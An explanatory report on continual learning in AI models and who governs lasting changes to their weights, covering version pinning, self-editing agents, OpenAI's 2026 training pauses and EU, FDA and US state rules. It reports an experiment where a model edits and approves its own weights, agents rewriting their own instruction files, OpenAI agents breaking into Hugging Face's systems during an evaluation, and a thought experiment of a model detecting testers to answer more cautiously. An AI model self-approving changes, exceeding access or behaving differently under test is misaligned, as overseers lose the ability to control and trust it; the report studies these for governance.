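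Most sessions probably have only a tiny remaining influence, since each is a small part of a batch of billions of tokens. The exception is a distinctive secret that the model has memorised, such as a password. After a researcher found in July 2026 that SpaceXAI's earlier Grok Build tool was uploading far more of customers' code than it needed, the company promised to delete everything it had received. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that affected developers might still have to replace their passwords and keys. The same precaution works when a secret may have reached a model's weights, because a replaced password is harmless even if the model can repeat it.

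## Who may make a change permanent

Control over lasting changes to a model consists of separate powers, which different parties can hold. A Cursor user, for example, can keep her future sessions out of training, but she cannot decide whether Cursor keeps using a checkpoint already trained on her earlier ones.

### Six powers over a write

Suppose a provider wants to train its coding assistant on the March library. An engineer proposes the update, and programmers' sessions supply the data. Testers compare the candidate with the old version, and a manager approves its release. If the new version fails in use, the operations staff can restore the old one. Someone also decides whether to tell the companies that build on the assistant. This last power matters, even though it looks the weakest, because a company can't test or object to a change it doesn't know about.

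The table shows who usually holds each power today when the model runs on the provider's own servers.

| Power | Provider | Deployer | User | Outside evaluator | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Any change | Prompts, tools, memory, sometimes an adapter | Own memory and preferences | Recommendations only | Notes and instruction files, where the software allows; weights in experiments |
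| Supply data | Chooses the training data | Its own examples and records | Sessions and ratings, often by default | Test questions | Its own outputs |
| Test | Every candidate | Versions it can reach, usually after release | By using the product | Versions the provider shares | Its own edits, in experiments |
| Approve | All changes to the shared weights | Its own prompts and tools, and when to switch versions while it has a choice | Some memory records | Rarely | Notes that it saves without asking |
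| Undo | Restores a saved checkpoint | Switches back while the old version is on offer | Deletes a memory record | No | Edits its own files again |
| Be told | Knows already | Usually of withdrawals, less reliably of small changes | Sometimes, in release notes | As agreed with the provider | Only if someone puts it in the prompt or training data |

The last column marks where software acts on a model's output without a person having to agree. It doesn't imply that a model has any right to these powers.

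The provider has almost all the control over a model's weights, while deployers and users mostly control the text given to the model. A company that downloads an open model, however, can keep the same weights for as long as it likes. Nobody else can change or withdraw them, but the company has to find and repair any faults itself.

### Versions that change or disappear

A deployer's main protection against unannounced changes is version pinning. The deployer's software requests a model by a dated name instead of a general one, and the provider keeps serving that version until its retirement. This protection depends heavily on the provider. Among the xAI aliases described earlier, a name dated 0304 led to the 0309 model.

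Pinning a version also fixes only the weights. The faults that made Claude worse in August 2025 were in Anthropic's servers, so they would also have affected customers who had pinned a version. A provider could publish a hash of its weights, but a deployer that never receives the weights cannot check it. The deployer can send the same test prompts every day and look for differences, although some will be random.

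Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed systems that includes silent updates among the ways a fluent system can go wrong. They suggest measuring *D*, the share of requests that two consecutive versions handle differently. Unlike the leakage that Usama and Qadir measure, *D* covers all requests and compares only the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. A provider could publish *D* and the kinds of request affected with every update. This would show whether an assistant had begun to approve refunds it used to refer to staff, but not whether its answers had become less accurate. Deployers could also calculate *D* for their own requests, but only if the provider keeps the old version available for a while after the update.

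Chatbot users usually can't choose to stay on a particular version of a model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In February 2026, the company permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, about two weeks after announcing the date. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which could be several hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's size.

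The protests in 2025 worked because OpenAI still had the model and was willing to serve it. Users could put pressure on the company as customers, but they couldn't reverse the decision themselves, and by 2026 their pressure no longer worked. OpenAI did give them notice the second time. Notice lets a developer test a replacement or switch suppliers, but it is much less help to someone who valued that particular model, because no replacement will behave in quite the same way.

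### Agents that edit their own instructions

Some personal agents keep a character file, with a name like soul.md, that describes how the agent should behave. Software loads the file into every session. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares it to a constitution. If the agent can edit the file, it can propose a change and put it into effect in a single output. For example, an agent that adds a sentence saying it will be more decisive may act on that sentence at the next request.

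A deployer can fairly easily restore the separation between proposing a change and approving it. The agent writes its proposed edit to a copy of the file, and the edit takes effect only after a person compares the copy with the original and accepts it. This works for a few edits a week, but at fifty a day the reviewer will probably start accepting them without reading them.

Tallam's main worry is that even careful reviewers can miss a long series of edits that each look reasonable but add up to behaviour nobody authorised, much as small losses can pass a release gate. He therefore recommends regularly comparing the agent's behaviour with a saved baseline, as well as reviewing individual edits. He also separates an agent's permission to act from its permission to change itself. A company might let an agent send emails but forbid it to rewrite the file that determines what kind of emails it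 sends.

### A model that approves its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the November experiment in which an open model edited its own weights. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, had access to its weights, its marked answers to maths problems and a Python session, and could run itself up to 20 times in a session to look for faults and try out edits.

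In Fan and colleagues' first procedure, the model alone decided whether to submit an edit. In the second, the researchers' software took over part of the testing. It held back 300 practice problems, tested the finished edit once on 256 of them, and reported the result. The model still decided whether to submit the edit, replying SUBMIT or WITHDRAW after the test.

The model kept no edit in three of the first eight sessions under the second procedure. The table shows the other five sessions, with gains in percentage points over the original model and standard errors for the edits the model submitted.

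| Session | Gain in the software's check | Decision | Gain on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 ± 1.2 | Submit | 0.5, which could be chance |
| 2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | Submit | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 6 | 0.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 8 | 2.5 ± 1.2 | Submit | 6.6 |

The model's decisions were sensible given the information it had. But the check gave the same result for session 1's edit, which may have done nothing, as for session 8's, which was the best. The check was small and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384.

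The check also compared each edit with the original model rather than with the edit it would replace. Session 8's edit therefore replaced session 2's despite a smaller gain in the check. Session 8's edit turned out to be better, but the same rule would have let a worse one through. Because the check covered only maths, an edit that also stopped the model from refusing dangerous requests could have passed.

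Self-approval failed badly in a smaller model, with nine billion weights. It tested its edits 18 times, but only on problems that the original had got wrong, so no test could have revealed a loss of accuracy. It then submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. In an earlier session, the 27-billion-weight model tried to withdraw its edit, but the software didn't run the code in its last message, so the edit stayed on the disk. Fan and colleagues counted it as withdrawn.

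Fan and colleagues ask for human approval after tests of safety as well as ability. They also point out that each edit is a short program, which people can read and reverse. That makes an edit easy to undo while the original weights are available, but reading the program helps less in deciding whether to approve it. Session 8's edit, for example, adds 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers, and nobody could tell from that how the model will behave.

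The security firm Irregular also reported in September 2026 that AI agents can retrain their own models.

### Why undoing is hard

A saved checkpoint makes it easy to reverse the latest update. An older one is harder to remove because later updates build on it. After ten updates, a model's weights are

θ₁₀ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀

where each Δ is the change made by one round of training. Suppose the provider traces a fault to the third update. It can restore θ₂, but then it loses the seven later updates as well. It can subtract Δ₃, but training calculated every later change with Δ₃ in place. If the fourth update partly corrected the third, subtracting Δ₃ leaves a correction to a fault that is no longer there. The result is also a model that nobody has tested.

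The remaining option is to restore θ₂ and repeat updates four to ten, as a provider would to remove a user's session. To keep this option, a provider has to save the data and settings for each round as well as the weights.

Other companies' work may depend on the update too. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which a general model is the basis for models for law or medicine, and those are the basis for models for particular products. An adapter trained on version 5 of a general model consists of adjustments to version 5's weights. If the provider goes back to version 2, the adapter may work badly or not at all, and every deployer with such an adapter has to retrain it.

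When a provider releases a new model, a deployer can stay on the old one and miss the improvements, or switch and rebuild the specialised abilities it had added. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies store those abilities in reusable form, as training data, separate weight changes and matching tests. They found limited public evidence that companies deliberately transferred abilities between versions for three of the 22 specialised models they reviewed, and none for the rest, though companies may do so without disclosing it.

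Undoing the visible change may not restore the old behaviour either. Tallam tested this with an assistant built on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original character file specified careful answers that admitted uncertainty, and an edited version specified short, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited file was in place, the assistant received requests from a team that wanted speed, and it could save what it learned to memory. Tallam then restored the original file but left the memory unchanged.

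A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to approve an odd-looking payment. Its scores for how decisive and caveat-free the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged:

| Character file | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Saved under the edited file | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Saved under the edited file | 5.4 |

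Tallam calculates the share of the change that survived as

*H* = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

So restoring the file reversed only about a third of the change. The experiment is very small, and a more basic weakness is that Tallam did not test the original file with the same team messages. Those messages included a request to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, which an assistant with the original file might have saved too. The 68% therefore can't be attributed to the edited file. The experiment does show that an operator who removes an instruction from one place should check whether memory holds another copy.

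Tallam also gives a rough formula for how hard each part of a system is to govern:

*g* = μ*c*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the part changes, *c* how strongly it affects what the system does later, *r* how easily people can reverse a change and *o* how easily they can observe one. All four run from 0 to 1. With his illustrative values, the character file scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. The ranking depends heavily on *r*, which he sets at 0.1 for weights. For a provider that keeps every checkpoint and can restore one within a day, 0.9 might be fairer, which would lower the score for weights to 0.10, well below memory. How easily a provider can roll back a change can therefore matter more than where the change is stored.

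### Proposals for records and memory

Jiang and colleagues want every update to come with an evidence package containing the test results, known regressions and diagnoses on which the company based its release decision. They also want a log of what changed, when, why and who approved it, and a tested way to restore the previous version. For the March library, such a log would let a deployer see that its older library had got worse, and let the provider find which later updates to repeat if it withdrew the March update.

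The proposal makes decisions traceable but doesn't specify who should make them. It's unclear how many companies work this way. The survey's review of public documents covers training methods but not these release practices.

Abbas and colleagues focus on memory, where writes are far more frequent. They want rules covering what a system may save, which requests may use a record, where the record came from, and when it expires. New information should go first into memory or a retrieval store, where someone can correct it. Only information that proves stable should reach the weights, and only after regression tests.

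Such a policy might let the coding assistant save a note about a project's folder structure without asking, for use in that project only. A note that relaxed a security setting would need a person's approval and would expire after a month. The software would have to identify which notes affect security, which is difficult because even a note that only states a fact can change the assistant's behaviour. Abbas and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it.

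They are more direct than Jiang and colleagues about who should decide. A deployed system has to keep the probability *p* of each serious kind of failure *k* below a limit:

*p_k* ≤ ε_*k*

An operator that sets its own limit ε_*k* benefits from setting it high, because more of its products then qualify as safe. Abbas and colleagues therefore want regulators, independent reviewers or the people who bear the risk to help set the limits, and want operators at least to publish the limits with reasons. The limits should also be met for each affected group separately, because a high failure rate among, say, speakers of one language can be missed if only the average is checked.

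### The training pauses of 2026

A company usually gives approval after training, when it decides whether to release the result. In 2026 OpenAI also began to withhold approval for the training itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons: in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking ability.

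According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller runs provided more evidence of how the models behaved. OpenAI also gave more people the power to stop work. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Work therefore stops when the teams are in doubt, as it does under the non-inferiority rule for releases.

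EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the pause as the company's own decision, in line with its commitment to step in when its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. He also called for common standards across the industry. OpenAI paused training again in September. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* had described how frontier training would resume with stronger defences.

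On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more regular procedure, in which companies would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case must explain why the results support the conclusion. For a training run, the claim might be that the model can't reach the internet, supported by a description of each barrier and the results of attempts to break through it.

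The proposal moves approval earlier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk process to models deployed externally and to some internal uses. But a model with tools can do harm during training, before anyone proposes a release, if it escapes its test environment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

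A company that updates its model's weights every five hours can't write a new safety case for each of the 144 updates a month. It would have to argue that the update procedure is safe within stated limits on the data, the reward and the size of each change, and stop updating when a change exceeds those limits.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the arrangement that followed. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to outside customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has used this power to pause training and to hold back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which put it at some disadvantage. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard, judged the evidence and chose when to resume. In Britain's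 nuclear industry, by contrast, the operator writes the safety case and an independent regulator assesses it.

### Central approval or local control

The best argument for central approval is that a model's mistakes can hurt people who never chose to use it. A deployer may accept an adapter that suits its task but also answers dangerous requests, because the harm falls on somebody else. The adapter trained on harmless Alpaca examples did answer such requests. A provider can also look inside the model for warning signs that a deployer can't see, and it can act quickly for everyone. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, and would have taken much longer if every customer had first had to agree.

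That episode also shows what is wrong with leaving approval to the provider alone. OpenAI released the sycophantic version despite its own testers' doubts because the trial results looked good. Central approval protects outsiders only if the approving body has reason to care about them. One remedy is to give somebody else the power to block an update. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asks for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). OpenAI has a commercial reason to want such rules because they would also bind its competitors, but that doesn't make them a bad idea.

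Deployers and users have a good case as well, because they know things the provider doesn't. If a deployer gets notice, access to both versions and enough time, its own tests may show that an update breaks its product even though the overall score rises. Users can judge better than anyone whether an assistant still suits their work.

Local control also has drawbacks. The provider has to keep old versions running, which ties up computing capacity, and those versions keep their faults. Users may prefer a version that is bad for them. Some of the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o valued its warmth, and users had liked the sycophantic version too.

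The dispute is easier to settle if the power to approve a change depends on whom the change affects. A person can approve a memory record that affects only them, and a deployer can approve a shared instruction file. A change to the weights that serve everybody needs the provider's approval and, for the riskiest models, approval from someone outside the company as well. Deployers could not veto such a change, but they could keep the old version for a fixed period while they test the new one. The provider could shorten that period for an urgent repair if it told deployers at once and explained why. A firm that still uses the older library could then keep the January assistant for a few months, unless that assistant was found to be writing security holes into the firm's code.

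## What the law counts as a changed model

Whoever approves an update relies on test results that apply only to the version tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that these results expire once a model keeps learning in use. Lawmakers have a similar problem. Because most AI rules attach duties to a particular model or product, lawmakers need a way to tell when a change has made it a new one.

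### How an evaluation expires

Suppose a government institute tests a model and reports that it gives no useful help with biological weapons. If the model then learns from its users, the public will soon be using versions the institute never tested. The report may be wrong about these versions, because further learning can weaken the model's refusals. Nobody can tell how much of the report still holds without repeating the tests.

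The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives three examples of how a coding assistant might change after passing its safety tests. It might learn a lot about exploiting software faults from legitimate discussions with security researchers. It might refuse less often, because many users who object to a refusal have an honest reason, and training that rewards satisfied users would favour giving in. Or it might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests, so that even repeating the tests would give the wrong result.

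These are thought experiments. The weakening of refusals has the best support, since Guo and colleagues produced it with 100 harmless examples. Cassano's remark that models can sometimes detect a fake environment lends some support to the case of the assistant that recognises testers, but it is not a measurement.

The premise that nobody repeats the tests is the easiest to dispute. Cursor ran its test suites on each checkpoint before release, and other providers could pay to do the same. The Oxford Martin reply is that a continuously tested model may learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. A provider can avoid this by keeping its own tests out of the training data. Outside evaluators who use the public product have less protection against this, because their sessions look like those of other users.

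A test report can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how a model gains abilities from extra computing per answer, better tools or restricted data. One example is Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first system of its kind to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Tests of the language model alone might not have predicted this.

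### Four remedies, mostly unfinished

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on drift, logs of updates, continuous certification, and separating the stable parts of a model from the parts that learn. It concedes that none of these is fully developed, but some are much closer to use than others.

A drift limit would require new tests whenever a model changed by more than a set amount from the version evaluators tested. Limiting how far the weights move, as In-Cell Learning does, only loosely limits changes in behaviour. A limit on changed answers would be more useful, but Usama and Qadir's did not work for open-ended chat.

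Logs are the easiest to introduce, and they help a provider trace a fault to an update. But reading the training data doesn't reveal what the model learned from it. For example, reading the Alpaca examples would not have revealed that training on them weakened refusals.

Adapters already keep new learning separate from the original weights, so it can be removed. But this separation doesn't preserve a model's refusals while the adapter is in use, as Guo and colleagues showed with LoRA.

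Continuous certification, the approach furthest from being used in practice, would give regulators a real-time view of how a model behaves. Anthropic has promised to test its live systems continuously, but it would be checking its own systems.

The Oxford Martin article also suggests monitoring the mechanisms inside a model. If researchers had identified 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps find damage before the model's answers changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and nobody has a mature way to follow features through training. Researchers could also monitor the wrong features. Guo and colleagues' models still recognised harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them, so a check on recognition alone would have missed the loss of refusals.

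### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is strictest about high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or controls part of a surgical robot. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements including accuracy, data and human oversight. These rules do not apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

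The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this is a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

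The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Under Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, learned changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 43 contains the matching rule. A hiring tool could retrain itself every month without the changes counting as substantial, as long as its original documents describe the retraining and the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

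Schnurr notes that a provider can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. A plan that allows "retraining on new data" would cover almost anything, while one that names the kind of data and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy for each group of applicants covers less but gives an inspector something to check.

His main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

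- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups.
- It lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provides. No code or training data changes, but different people get interviews.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

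In June 2026 the Commission was still writing its guidance on such cases. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and do not count, like those the EU already has for medical software. His paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in predictable rules, but regulators are also unsure about the unclear cases.

### When a general-purpose model becomes somebody else's

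Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run. It remains the same model whatever the provider later does to it, before or after release, so even daily fine-tuning by the provider doesn't create a new one.

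The provider's duties last as long as the model does, so this is less of a loophole than it sounds. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses "systemic risk", continuously assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

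A different company that modifies the model becomes its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a sign of this, the European Commission uses the amount of computing:

*C*_modification > *C*_original / 3

A company that doesn't know *C*_original and can't estimate it uses a fixed limit instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company that knows this can use up to 10²⁶, about 30 times the fixed limit. A provider can therefore lower the limit for its own customers by keeping its training figures secret.

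Few companies will reach either limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines describe the test as primarily forward-looking. Companies can calculate whether a change reaches the limit, but the test may miss changes that alter behaviour substantially with little computing, as Afdideh and colleagues note with reference to Hacker and Holweg. The Commission could in principle still treat such a change as significant, because the limit is only indicative.

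### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise future changes to a device together with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts. Imagine a company that sells software for estimating a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of an operation. Its plan might contain:

1. A description of the modifications. Once a year the company will recalibrate the model on recent patients, without changing its inputs or its purpose.
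2. A modification protocol, which says how the company will collect data, retrain the model and test it. The new version must be at least as accurate overall as the authorised one, and no more than one percentage point worse for any age group. If it fails, the company keeps the old version.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks. Estimates for elderly patients should improve, but the recent data may come mostly from a few large hospitals.

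If an update follows the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without a new application. Extending the software to children would need one, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

The method depends on how precise the plan is. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that past and current submissions persistently omit information, including technical details an outsider would need to judge a model's reliability and its changes.

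A good plan can still miss effects on other products. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses a similar risk model alongside three other AI systems. One recommends doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with high-risk patients. Another monitors patients on the ward and sets off its alarm sooner for those with a high risk score. A third allocates beds, partly using the ward system's predictions. When the risk model's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, the same score comes to represent a slightly different level of risk. The ward alarm may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it. None of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification, and the maker of the risk model may not know that the others depend on it.

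### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards that total. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework explains how they themselves decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law.

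Both laws use the amount of computing in training to identify the models that matter. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects this measure to become less reliable if models gain abilities through use. If each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users, and a rule that applies model by model may become unworkable.

### One assistant, updated every night

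To compare the rules, suppose a provider updates a general-purpose assistant's weights every night. At the start of the year, the assistant answers 2% of dangerous requests of a certain kind. Each update raises that rate by 0.05 percentage points, too little for an ordinary release gate to detect. After a year, the assistant answers about 20%.

| Rule | What a change is compared with | One night's update | The year's total |
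|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model updated by its provider | No fixed version, since it remains the same model | No new duty | No new duty, but the provider must assess systemic risk throughout |
| EU, general-purpose model updated by another company | The computing used to train the original | Far below the limit | Depends on the computing used |
| EU, high-risk system built on the model | The initial conformity assessment | Exempt if planned and assessed in advance | New assessment if it goes beyond the plan |
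| FDA, medical device built on the model | The authorised plan | Allowed if it meets the plan's tests | New application if it goes beyond the plan |
| California and New York | The developer's own criterion | Almost certainly no report | A report, if the criterion counts accumulated change |

The rules for high-risk systems and medical devices seem strongest in principle. They measure changes against an original assessment or plan, so a company can't avoid them by making the changes one at a time. But someone still has to measure the cumulative change, and a hiring tool's plan would probably not include a test for dangerous requests. The rules also apply to products built on the assistant rather than to the assistant itself, and the makers of those products may not control the nightly updates or even know about them. Such a maker would be safest with a pinned version.

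The EU's duty to assess systemic risk does cover the assistant, however small each update is. Whether the duty works depends on which versions the provider compares. A provider that compares tonight's version only with last night's can assess the risk every day and still miss the 18-point increase that it would find by comparing tonight's version with last year's.

If another company makes the updates, whether the rule applies depends on how much computing they use, which has little to do with how the model behaves. A company that each night used 0.1% of the computing used to train the original model would pass the one-third limit on the 334th night, if all the updates count as one modification. At 0.05% a night, it would use only about 18% in a year and remain outside the rule, even if the assistant ended up just as dangerous. If each night's update counts separately, the company would never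 reach the limit at either rate.

In California, when a report is due depends on how the developer worded its own framework. If the developer promised a report after any new base model, none is due during the year. If it promised one whenever dangerous answers have risen by more than two points since the last report, the first is due after about six weeks.

### Who is liable for what a model learns

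These rules determine who must test a changed model, but not who pays for any harm it causes. The European Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to liability law.

Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, uses an insurance tool to illustrate the difficulty. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the tool for some time, and it learns from her work to discriminate illegally against clients, though she never intended this.

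There is a case for holding each of the three responsible. The agent's use caused the change, but she is probably the least able to understand or prevent it. The developer knows most about such models, but its own version did not discriminate. The software company adapted a general tool for an industry with known risks of discrimination, so it could have tested for them. But the version it sold may have passed those tests. At present the AI laboratories usually have both the expertise and the control, which makes them natural targets for regulation. If models learn in use, some of that control would move to people with far less expertise.

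How serious this is depends on where the learning happens. Cursor chose the reward, ran the training and released each checkpoint to everyone, so it kept both knowledge of the model and control over it. The problem is harder when a separate copy learns for each customer, especially on the customer's own computers. The European Commission suggests that when a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. If the same factor applied to liability, whoever hosts the copy would usually be liable.

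A court would also need evidence of when the discrimination began. If each company had saved the version it handed on, experts could test every version on the same insurance applications and find the first that treated clients unequally. Without saved versions, the three parties could keep blaming one another. This is a practical reason to require companies to keep old versions as well as logs.

Someone who deliberately trains a model to break the law is an easier case, but Wilf-Townsend notes that such people may be hard to find or unable to pay. Regulators might then want to monitor individual copies, which would raise privacy concerns, or restrict how developers let their models change.

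### Regular inspections instead of a test before release

Many proposed regulations have a company train a model, pass a set of checks and then deploy it. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that if a company updates its base model every day from millions of sessions, there is no longer a separate point between training and deployment. He concludes that governments that want safety evaluations should inspect providers monthly or quarterly. He also thinks it unwise to fix a safety regime now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, and the law would entrench an outdated approach.

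Inspections would work well against slow change. In the example of the nightly updates, the share of dangerous requests answered would rise by 4.5 points in the first 90 days, which an inspector could detect by comparing the current version with the January one in a moderately large test. Inspections would work less well against sudden faults, because a fault that arrived the day after a quarterly inspection could last three months. The sycophantic GPT-4o had to be withdrawn within days, and only a better check before release could have kept it from users. Inspectors would also have to choose their dates, or the saved checkpoints they examine, at random. Otherwise, a provider could hold back risky updates until the inspectors had left.

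The argument for waiting is weaker. Continual learning has not replaced the release of distinct new models, and testing those models before release still gives useful evidence about them. Goemans and colleagues accept that continual learning could further weaken governance based on such tests, but they want to keep the tests and add other measures. Some of them work for a company that would have to follow these rules, so they have no obvious reason to overstate the case for keeping the tests. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning may never arrive, but he advises against relying on that and calls for legal frameworks that can cope with frequent change.

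Dwarkesh Patel is right that laws are slow to correct. The EU had to amend the AI Act to postpone the start of its high-risk rules. But lawmakers can put details that are likely to become outdated in documents that are easier to change. The European Commission can adjust the Act's computing thresholds without a new law, and has said it will review its guidelines as technology develops. Those guidelines already allow a mix of the two approaches, since they suggest thorough risk assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions in a model's life.

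## The prediction that weight updates will become easy

Many AI researchers expect lasting weight updates to become routine, but they often mean different things by it. Someone who predicts that continual learning will soon be solved may be making any of four claims:

- **Cheap updates:** computing a change to the weights takes little time or money.
- **Harmless updates:** learning something new no longer damages what the model could already do.
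- **Daily updates:** providers change the weights of general-purpose models every day, using what happened in deployment.
- **Separate weights:** each user or firm gets its own version of the model, which learns from its own work.

One claim can come true without the others. A weight update can take little compute and still damage the model. A provider could also update one shared model every day without giving anyone separate weights.

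### The forecasts so far

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer reported that their remarks made some people wonder whether Anthropic knew something other researchers didn't.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, gives a more specific forecast. In January 2027, a fictional company trains a model called Agent-2 continuously, replacing its weights every day with a version trained on data that the previous day's version generated. Unlike the daily updates in the list above, these rely mostly on practice tasks and synthetic data. The company also keeps Agent-2 for internal use, so outsiders might not know if this happened.

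The table shows how the main forecasts looked in early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Summer 2025 | Continual learning is easier than it seems | No date to check |
| Douglas | December 2025 | A satisfying solution in 2026 | No public sign of one in the weights of a general model |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skill files and context will be good enough, and this will be clear within the year | Companies use them widely, but people still dispute whether they are enough |
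| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Daily weight updates inside a leading company from January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | 50% chance by the end of 2028 that AI learns on the job as well as a person | Open |
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | 50% chance of the same by 2032 | Open |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade to fix the faults of AI agents, including this one | Open |

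Douglas did not define "satisfying", so he could point to the memory features that companies released in 2026. In October, for example, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) announced models with "Active Memory", which carries relevant details from one conversation to the next. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said it works across "days, weeks, months" (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). Meta has not explained the mechanism, so the feature is not evidence that the weights change. If Douglas meant weight updates, his forecast has almost certainly failed, unless a laboratory has solved the problem in secret.

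The daily updates that *AI 2027* forecasts for January 2027 may also come late. Its writers later estimated that measured progress up to the end of 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would become 32, which moves the daily updates to around December 2027. As of March 2026, Cursor was already updating a model more often than Agent-2 is updated in the scenario, but only a coding model.

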